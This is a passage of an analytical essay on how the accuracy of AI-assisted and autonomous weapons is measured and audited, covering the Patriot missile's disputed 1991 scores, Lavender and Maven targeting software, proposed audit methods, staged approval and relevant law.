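| Others flagged | 97,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of those flagged who are fighters | 22% | 90% |
| Share of others correctly left alone | 90% | 99.7% |

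The second system is far better, but a spokesman could describe both in the same words. He could also use "accuracy" to mean the share of all adults the software classifies correctly. By that measure, software that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate.

The two systems differ so much because fighters are rare in this population. If half of the adults were fighters, 90% of the people the first system flagged would be fighters too.

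### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot's task in 1991 was to shoot down missiles, so its success rate is not a rate of wrongful engagements. But few wartime claims about a weapon have had so much outside checking. Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries fired at about 44 of them. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. The figures then fell:

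| When | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the war | 41 out of 42 | President George H. W. Bush |
| March 1991 | 96% | US Army |
| May 1991 | 69% | US Army |
| April 1992 | 59% | US Army |
| April 1992, high-confidence cases only | 25% | US Army |
| September 1992, strong evidence only | 9% | GAO |

The Army's first three figures come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists. The last row comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which also found weaker evidence of success for another 16% of engagements. The 9% is the share of engagements for which the Army had strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with holes from Patriot fragments, and is not an estimate of how often Patriot worked.

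Part of the trouble was how success was defined. A Patriot missile exploded near its target and sprayed it with metal pellets. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill and the computer would still record a probable kill. *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's 1992 testimony for GAO, cites several instances in which operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

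The denominator was also incomplete. American and Israeli batteries launched 158 Patriots. About 24 of these were accidental launches at empty sky and another 47 were fired at debris from Scuds that had broken up, according to a press report cited in the notes to *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war* (1993). Those 71 missiles were 45% of the total, but Davis found that the Army's assessment did not give the number of false targets. For an autonomous weapon, this would be one of the most important figures, because it measures the weapon's choice of targets.

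A success rate per Scud engaged also omits the attack that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, because the Patriot battery never fired. A rounding error in its computer's clock had grown to a third of a second after about 100 hours of running, enough to make the radar look 687 metres away from the right place.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders decided against attaching external recorders because they feared these could shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and two weeks before the Dhahran attack, in which soldiers died, their data showed that the system was losing accuracy. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

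Without recordings, the Army relied heavily on searches for damage on the ground. One of its main sources, an engineer's report, assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it. But some units never looked, and the engineer spent only 24 days in Saudi Arabia, visiting craters days or weeks after the impact. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank. If Patriot had destroyed none of 40 warheads and searchers had found damage from only 20, the Army would have reported a success rate of 50% using this method.

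A small team of Army officials, mostly from the office that managed Patriot, did the scoring. Raytheon, the manufacturer, helped, and by April 1992 the Army had paid it $520,000 for its analysis.

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, which gave outsiders some evidence of their own. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), the MIT researchers Lewis and Postol looked for misses in the footage. A Patriot was likely to destroy a warhead only from within 5 to 10 metres. Ordinary video has 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel about 70 metres between frames, so the footage could not confirm a hit, but it could reveal a miss if the Patriot exploded far enough from the Scud.

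Peter Zimmerman, an analyst at CSIS, objected that the Scud keeps moving until the camera takes the next frame, so even a perfect interception looks late. That is true of small gaps between the Scud and the Patriot's explosion, but Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud travelled between frames. They could score 27 to 29 engagements, and found at least 26 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army's 59% success rate implied only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the two results conflict even if Patriot succeeded in every engagement that nobody filmed.

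Sullivan and colleagues judged the video method sound, although they did not measure the tapes themselves. Other experts told GAO (1992) that television footage was unreliable because it lacked depth and was often poor in quality. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), Zimmerman and two Raytheon employees, Stein and Kantelis, disputed the physicists' review at length. Israel's wartime chief of staff and a former defence minister said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The success rate was probably very low, but the safest conclusion is GAO's, that the data to calculate it do not exist.

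### Lavender

Lavender is software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. Fortune (2024) therefore treats it as a different danger from "Terminator-style" weapons. But its reported accuracy is still relevant, because an autonomous weapon that attacked people might rely on similar software.

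The figure comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The Guardian's report used the same six sources, as The Conversation points out, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically, about two weeks into the war.

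The 90% figure is more informative than most wartime figures. The staff sampled people whom Lavender had flagged, so it apparently describes the better of the two systems in the table. The sample was also reasonably large. If it contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 86% to 93%. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, and if the sample was representative of them, about 3,700 had no such affiliation.

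The weak point is how the staff checked whether the software was right. If they looked at the same phone records and intelligence files as the software, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is not enough to make someone a lawful target, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians.

Mistakes could also arise between marking a person and bombing him. One source told Abraham that targets sometimes gave their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, who was then bombed at home with his family. Common Dreams quotes the source as saying, "These were most of the mistakes caused by Lavender." If the staff checked only whether the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas, they would have counted such a case as correct.

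The 90% figure also excludes everyone else in the house. Suppose each strike killed the person marked and four relatives who were not fighters. Even if 90% of the people Lavender marked were fighters, only 18% of the dead would be.

Human approval seems to have removed few of these mistakes. In the extract in Longreads (2024), a source said that officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, only checking that the target was a man. That check could catch the error if the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not if it had marked a male civilian.

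Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny Lavender existed. In a statement to the Guardian, the army called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's rules may well have required this while officers under pressure ignored them. But the statement gave no error rate, and nobody outside the army appears to have checked the 90% accuracy figure.

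### Maven and the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps planners find and prioritise targets. Like Lavender, it advises people and is not an autonomous weapon.

In 2024, Bloomberg reported a rare comparison between Maven and people. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell to less than 30% in snow. These figures are old for software that changes often. They also don't count how often trucks were mistaken for tanks, so soldiers who called every vehicle a tank would have scored 100%. Bloomberg did not explain how the Army chose the images or whether the soldiers and the software were tested on the same ones.

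Most later claims about Maven concern speed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes before the American attack on Iran in February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information and that people made the final decisions. None of these claims includes an error rate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

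One of the targets on the first day was the primary school in Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. The newspapers that relayed Bloomberg's report add little independent evidence. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Walls had separated the school from the military compound since about 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system from the one targeting staff used.

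Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to detect that the information was out of date. Palantir replied that the data Maven used and the task of finding flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed the rush to finish the target list and cuts to the civilian protection teams, which had not reviewed the site.

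The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It also doesn't settle whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether planners would have attacked it without Maven. So nobody can fairly count the strike as an error by an autonomous weapon. The better-supported conclusion is that people relied on software for a check that its maker says was not part of its function.

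The strike also shows that an accuracy figure can be wrong when the ground truth comes from the army's own files. If auditors had checked Maven's targets against the main database, they would have counted the school as a correct target.

The 0.1% error rate obtained by dividing one school by 1,000 targets is close to meaningless, because it counts only errors that became known. The world learned about Minab because so many children died. A missile that hit a civilian warehouse at night might have gone unnoticed.

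After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools for finding outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. Judging whether they work would require knowing how many bad targets they missed and how many good ones they wrongly flagged.

### What secrecy protects

Armies have a good reason to keep some accuracy results secret. If Maven still recognises few tanks in snow, an enemy who has read Bloomberg's report could move its tanks in snow to avoid detection.

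Even an overall error rate can help the enemy if the army publishes it too often. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 5% in the week after the enemy starts using a new decoy. The enemy then knows the decoy works. An annual figure would reveal much less.

But most of the checklist can be public even when the failure conditions are secret, because knowing that auditors chose 500 attacks at random and asked hospitals who had died doesn't help an enemy fool a drone. The enemy usually knows when and where it was attacked, so an army could often publish the times and places of its strikes after a delay. This would give journalists and aid groups a denominator for error rates and tell them where to look for victims. The army would have to leave out covert attacks and any that revealed the position of its own forces.

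Secrecy was also a smaller obstacle in the Patriot dispute than missing data, which the Army had never collected. The Army kept its detailed scores classified while officials praised the weapon in public, but Sullivan and colleagues say that nobody involved, including the Army, ever claimed to need a closed session to explain their findings.

### Checking without publishing the evidence

The oldest method is to let auditors with security clearances read the secret files and publish only their conclusions. GAO did this with Patriot, and so did Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service. His *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992) criticised the Army's methods without revealing its classified scores. *Time* reports that he told Congress the Army's data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead.

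Auditors with security clearance can expose a weak claim, but they can't recover data that nobody recorded. They also need to be independent of the people who bought and built the weapon. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that it is a mistake to let only the programme office and the manufacturer study a new weapon's performance after a war. They wanted the Army to release at least its score for each Scud and its confidence in that score, so that outsiders could compare them with the videos.

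Sealed test sets could help an army check its own software updates, and they would also let outsiders test recognition software. An independent laboratory would keep the images, limit how many versions a developer could submit and publish only the error rates. For software like Maven, the set could include barracks still in use and former barracks that are now schools or clinics. The laboratory could then measure how often Palantir's new tools mistake a school or clinic for an active barracks, and how often they make the opposite mistake.

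Airport supervisors sometimes insert false images of guns into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. Auditors could test the officers who approve targets in a similar way, by putting known civilian sites into a list awaiting approval and counting how many the officers reject. This would be dangerous during a war, because someone might attack a planted site before the auditors withdrew it. An exercise would be safer, although officers would probably take more than 20 seconds over each target if they knew auditors were watching.

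Tamper-evident records could reveal whether an army has rewritten its logs after an embarrassing attack. One way to create them is with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. An army could send the hash of each day's engagement logs to an outside institution without revealing anything about the attacks. When cleared auditors read the logs two years later, they could recalculate the hashes and compare them with the originals to see whether anyone had altered the logs. An outsider might guess the contents of a very short log by hashing every likely version, so the army should add a long random number to each file before hashing it.

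A hash can't show that a log was true or complete when the army made it. To find missing logs, auditors would have to compare the logs they have with records of how many drones the army issued and how many came back. An army could also deposit a hash of its scoring rules, including its definition of success, before a war. The US Army changed its assessment of Patriot several times, and depositing a hash of its rules beforehand would at least have let outsiders check whether it had changed those too.

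Rival states would find it much harder to check each other. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the task with checking compliance with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. No measurement taken from outside an AI model reveals how it will behave, so rivals would have to agree to share things like code, training data and logs, with safeguards for their secrets.

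*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses "verification" to mean checking that a state is complying with a treaty. It proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystem that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from, while the rest of the software stays secret. If a command could come from the secret part, inspectors would assume that AI might control the firing. They could later use hashes to check that the approved code had not changed.

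Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state could cheat, and says engineers still need to establish whether these methods are practical. Even if the methods worked, they would show only whether AI can fire the weapon, which could help enforce a rule that a person must approve each attack. To check a claim that the weapon chooses targets as well as humans do, inspectors would have to see the cases it gets wrong, which are what an army most needs to hide from a rival.

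## Approving a weapon for a limited use, in stages

Inspectors have less to check if an army claims only that a weapon does one job well in one kind of place. Several opponents of a ban think that armies should make narrow claims like this and that nobody should try to certify autonomous killing in general. An authority would approve one use, such as attacking tanks in a declared stretch of desert, and consider a second use after seeing how the first went.

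### Reliable at what, where and in whose hands

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and a particular user. Even a rifle's jam rate depends on whether someone fires it in a laboratory, a forest, a swamp or a desert, and a marine who keeps sand out of the breech will have fewer jams than a novice. An autonomous weapon depends on more people than a rifle does, because someone has to maintain the machine, fix its software and arm it. A laboratory score doesn't measure how well they do this. On this view, "autonomous weapons can't recognise civilians" and "this drone is 95% accurate" are both incomplete because neither specifies the task or the user.

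Wood would therefore compare soldiers using autonomous weapons with soldiers using ordinary ones, not machines with humans. This comparison is better than most because it includes mistakes by the commanders who deploy the weapons. One of his examples is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires one where both are present and it hits the civilian transmitter, Wood considers the missile reliable and the commander negligent. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but the strike is still a wrongful engagement, and an army that tested only the missile would not know how often its officers make this mistake.

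If a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the setting and the crew, test results from one combination of these may not apply to another. An army that wants to use a drone for three tasks, in six settings, with two kinds of crew has 36 combinations to test. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks without an error for each combination, or 10,764 in all. Testers can pool the results from two similar deserts, but they then have to justify treating them as similar. Limited approval therefore reduces the testing needed only if the army will use the weapon in few combinations.

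### Air combat in closed airspace

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając bases the example of a safe use on American plans for drones that fly alongside piloted fighters. The drones would attack aircraft only inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there would be military, and Zając says the crew of a modern warplane can leave the fight only by bailing out, so any aircraft that isn't friendly would be a lawful target. The ICRC's proposed limits would seem to allow this, since a warplane is military by nature and the drone targets the aircraft rather than its crew.

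Most of the evidence for such a use would be about which aircraft fly in the area, not the drone's ability to recognise airliners. If the drone attacks everything it can't identify as friendly, and one in 1,000 of those aircraft is civilian, 0.1% of its attacks will be wrongful. An army can estimate that share from radar records before it fires anything, which is much easier than finding out how software will classify people in a town.

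But someone has to keep the airspace closed. In peacetime, a country's aviation authority announces the closure, and airlines and air traffic controllers follow it, but an airliner can still enter by mistake. In 1983, a navigation error took a Korean airliner into prohibited Soviet airspace, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing 269 people. The authority can also close too little airspace. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting in its east only up to 32,000 feet. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at 33,000 feet, killing all 298 people on board.

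Even an air force that controls a zone can lose track of who is in it. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters in a no-fly zone that the United States was enforcing over Iraq. Technology and Society explains that someone on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know.

Neither side can close the airspace over a front line for both sides. An air force can announce a zone, but the announcement doesn't make a civilian aircraft inside it a lawful target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo. The judges rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they occurred, and looked at who the victims were in each incident.

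Zając accepts that using the drones outside the zone, by order or through a malfunction, would probably be a problem, but replies that this is true of any weapon that people use inappropriately. However, a pilot who strays out of the zone may still recognise an airliner, while a drone approved because its zone had no civilian aircraft may never have been tested with one. An authority should therefore also test how the drone responds to a civilian aircraft, even if it should never encounter one.

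Wood gives a similar example on the ground, in which drones clear an enemy trench within a small area and a short time. He compares this to shelling the trench, which doesn't require gunners to make a new judgement for each shell. This is a reasonable comparison with humans, since an army without drones might well use artillery. However, soldiers in a trench can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. Gunners can stop if they hear that the soldiers are surrendering, but a drone without a radio link has to recognise the surrender itself.

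### Widening a use step by step

Regan and Davidovic, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that states have a moral duty to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before deploying them, and in many cases to deploy them gradually. They endorse two methods from the testing literature. In "graded autonomy", an army slowly increases the risk of the tasks a system performs unsupervised, as hospitals do with junior doctors. In "limited capability fielding", it certifies only some of the system's functions at first. For example, a drone might at first only find and follow tanks, with its ability to attack switched off.

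Regan and Davidovic also want testers to repeat some tests whenever a weapon moves to a new environment, and to decide when accumulated changes amount to a new weapon. At each step, testers would compare the weapon with the alternatives, including giving part of the job back to a person. They accept that testers may not be able to quantify the risk precisely, so they want systems that do little harm when they fail.

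The rule of three gives a rough idea of what each step could cost. After *n* independent attacks without a wrongful engagement, the weapon's error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the authority then allows another *n* attacks, and the weapon is as bad as the record permits, about three of them will be wrongful. If none is, the authority can double the number again:

| Attacks so far without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Attacks allowed next | Expected wrongful attacks at that bound |
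|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 60 | 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 120 | 2.5% | 120 | 3 |
| 240 | 1.25% | 240 | 3 |

After the last step, the army would have 480 attacks without an error and an upper bound of about 0.6% on the error rate. If investigators could establish the facts of each attack before the next one, the army could stop after a single wrongful attack. But investigations take time, so it would probably finish each batch before learning the results.

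This largely solves the problem that use requires evidence and evidence requires use, at the risk of a few wrongful engagements in each batch. But the doubling works only while the use stays the same. If the drone moves from the desert to a town, its 480 attacks on desert tanks are weak evidence of how it will perform there, and the count has to restart almost from zero.

### Certification by people

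In Technology and Society, Cummings wants people to certify autonomous weapons in advance because she thinks human control at the moment of firing often does little good. A pilot who is under fire, short of time and busy flying the aircraft is in a poor position to judge a target.

She describes two decisions. A senior commander certifies that a target is lawful under specified conditions. The weapon's designers and testers then have to establish whether it is more likely than a human to identify that target correctly. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she would require a weapon to prove itself "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". A weapon that only matched soldiers would fail. She thinks the Tomahawk missile already meets her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that these are a small share of all targets.

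Cummings wrote in 2019 that vision systems based on machine learning were nowhere near good enough, and that engineers didn't know how to test them for errors. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then. Her point about testing is less dated, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI largely supports it. She also wants to end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason not to exaggerate what their weapons can do.

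### A trial in which people do the firing

Before an army lets a drone attack by itself, it can have the software record which vehicles it would attack while a crew separately chooses what to hit. Investigators later establish what each destroyed vehicle was and check whether the software would have attacked it too.

The trouble is that they find out the truth mainly about the vehicles that people chose to attack. If the software would have attacked a truck that the crew left alone, the truck drives away and nobody learns what it was. Suppose that crews and software both look at 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military and 800 civilian:

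| | Crew attacked | Crew spared |
|---|---|---|
| Military, software would attack | 175 | 15 |
| Military, software would spare | 5 | 5 |
| Civilian, software would attack | 8 | 32 |
| Civilian, software would spare | 8 | 752 |

The crews attacked 16 civilian vehicles. The software would have attacked only 8 of those, so investigators who looked only at the wrecks would conclude that it halves the number of wrongful attacks. But it would also have attacked 32 civilian vehicles that the crews spared, for a total of 40, two and a half times as many as the crews attacked. A comparison based on the wrecks could never show the software making more wrongful attacks than the crews, because it leaves out every vehicle that only the software would have attacked.

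Researchers who compare judges with software in bail decisions call this the selective labels problem. A court can find out whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge releases him. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who hear similar cases. An army could similarly compare commanders who approve few attacks with those who approve more, but the extra attacks might kill civilians.

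It would be better to find out what the spared vehicles were. In the example, the crews spared only 47 vehicles that the software would have attacked. A reconnaissance drone could follow a random sample of them to see whether they end up at a barracks or a farm. This would be harder with people, who can disappear into a building and come out looking different. Investigators also shouldn't assume that a crew spared a vehicle because it looked civilian, since the crew may have run out of missiles or seen bystanders nearby.

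The crews must not see the software's choices before making their own, because people accept a computer's suggestions too readily. But hiding those choices means the army gets no help from the software during the trial, and commanders will want to use it. One compromise is to show crews the suggestions in a randomly chosen half of cases. The army would then get some help from the software and could measure how much the suggestions change crews' decisions.

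### What reviews and rules require

Article 36 already allows a state to approve a weapon for some uses and not others. A state's lawyers must decide whether the weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances", so they could accept a drone for deserts and reject it for towns. At the United Nations talks, Mexico's delegate said that legal reviews are needed to identify a weapon's uses and the necessary conditions in advance, according to an automatic UN transcript. But Article 36 sets no level of reliability, and it binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which do not include the United States.

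The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Sari's 2026 paper still cites the January 2023 version, which requires developers to show in realistic tests that a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

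After a software change, testers have to check that the safety features still work. A weapon may also need a new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or the expected countermeasures change substantially. This is close to approving a weapon for a limited use, but the directive requires no particular error rate, number of test attacks or comparison with soldiers. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when there is likely to be the least time for testing.

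In its December 2025 draft, the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, similarly says states should test weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operational environments. States should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should carry out a new review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. An army that retrains its software every few weeks would have to decide each time whether the change was significant, which it may not know until it has tested the new version.

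Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, wanted these provisions to become binding law. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had gone. The paragraph on legal reviews had used "should" in the December draft. Another United Nations transcript records that, a few hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate described it as one of the paragraphs worded with "must". The delegate added that Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, understood such wording to restate each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the stronger word gives Turkey no new duty to review its weapons.

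The November review conference did not decide whether the planned instrument would be legally binding, and A News reports that the experts can make a recommendation on this. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Until states agree on a binding one, each will largely decide for itself how much testing a weapon needs.

### Checks that remain after launch

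Approving a weapon for a limited use doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides target verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one those judgements were about. A commander can establish before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the object in front of the drone may still be a lorry.

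Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when they switch an autonomous weapon on, because the weapon hasn't found its target yet, so the duty to verify continues until the attack. He disagrees with the ICRC, which he reads as requiring the operator to finish verifying before launch. His view fits better with how these weapons work. Under it, testers would also check whether the drone holds fire when it can't see clearly.

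A similar problem affects the rule against causing disproportionate harm to civilians. Commanders have to weigh that harm against the military value of a particular target, so they can't finish the assessment before anyone knows what the target is. This matters much more in a town than in an empty desert, which is another reason to begin with narrow uses.

The law also doesn't require attackers to be right every time. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, but states disagree about how sure they must be before attacking. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. If a weapon attacked vehicles that each had a 51% chance of being military, every attack would meet Norway's threshold, but almost half would hit civilian vehicles. Meeting a legal standard of certainty therefore isn't enough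 to show that a weapon chooses targets as well as humans do.

### Pressure to widen the use

An army with a drone approved only for the desert will want to use it when the fighting reaches a town. Armies have used both the Patriot air-defense system and cluster munitions in conditions that their designers or advocates did not have in mind.

Regan and Davidovic are particularly worried about pressure from rival states. Outsiders can't see how much AI a weapon contains, so each state may assume that its rival is ahead and cut its testing short. They suggest that governments stop talking about an AI arms race, publish their testing procedures without the technical details, and perhaps let outsiders watch a system operate. These measures might help in peacetime, but a government that is losing a war has much stronger reasons to rush testing.

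Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the UN experts to keep a measure that lets only humans change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. This would stop the software from widening its own use, but here the pressure to widen it comes from people. It would probably help more if each approval expired after a few months unless the army produced new evidence, and if only someone outside the chain of command could extend it.

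The enemy can also exploit the limits. If it learns that the drones attack tanks only in open desert, it may move its tanks into villages. Soldiers would then have to fight the tanks among people's houses, which could harm civilians even if the drones never hit one. Counting only the drones' wrongful engagements would miss this harm. The enemy could also send civilian trucks through the approved area, so the army would have to keep checking who was there after the approval.

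### The people living where the first attacks happen

A trial in which people do the firing adds little danger for civilians if the crews don't see the software's suggestions. The danger increases when the drone first attacks by itself. Suppose it has made 30 attacks without an error. If it is as bad as that record allows, another 30 attacks could include about three wrongful ones. Soldiers who are wrong 2% of the time would make 0.6 wrongful attacks in 30, on average. Civilians in the area could therefore suffer between two and three extra wrongful attacks so that the army can learn how good its drone is.

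Unlike patients in a drug trial, civilians near a front line usually can't consent to the trial or leave it, and many of them are citizens of the other side. The army may expect the drone to be safer for them than its soldiers are, but it is running the trial to find out. If the army is wrong, a few people bear more risk so that others may later bear less, which is the kind of policy most people found unfair in Simpson and Müller's example.

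The army can reduce the danger by first using the weapon at sea, in closed airspace or along a front that civilians have left. But if it later wants to use the weapon in towns, someone will have to authorise the first attack among civilians using evidence from places where there were none.
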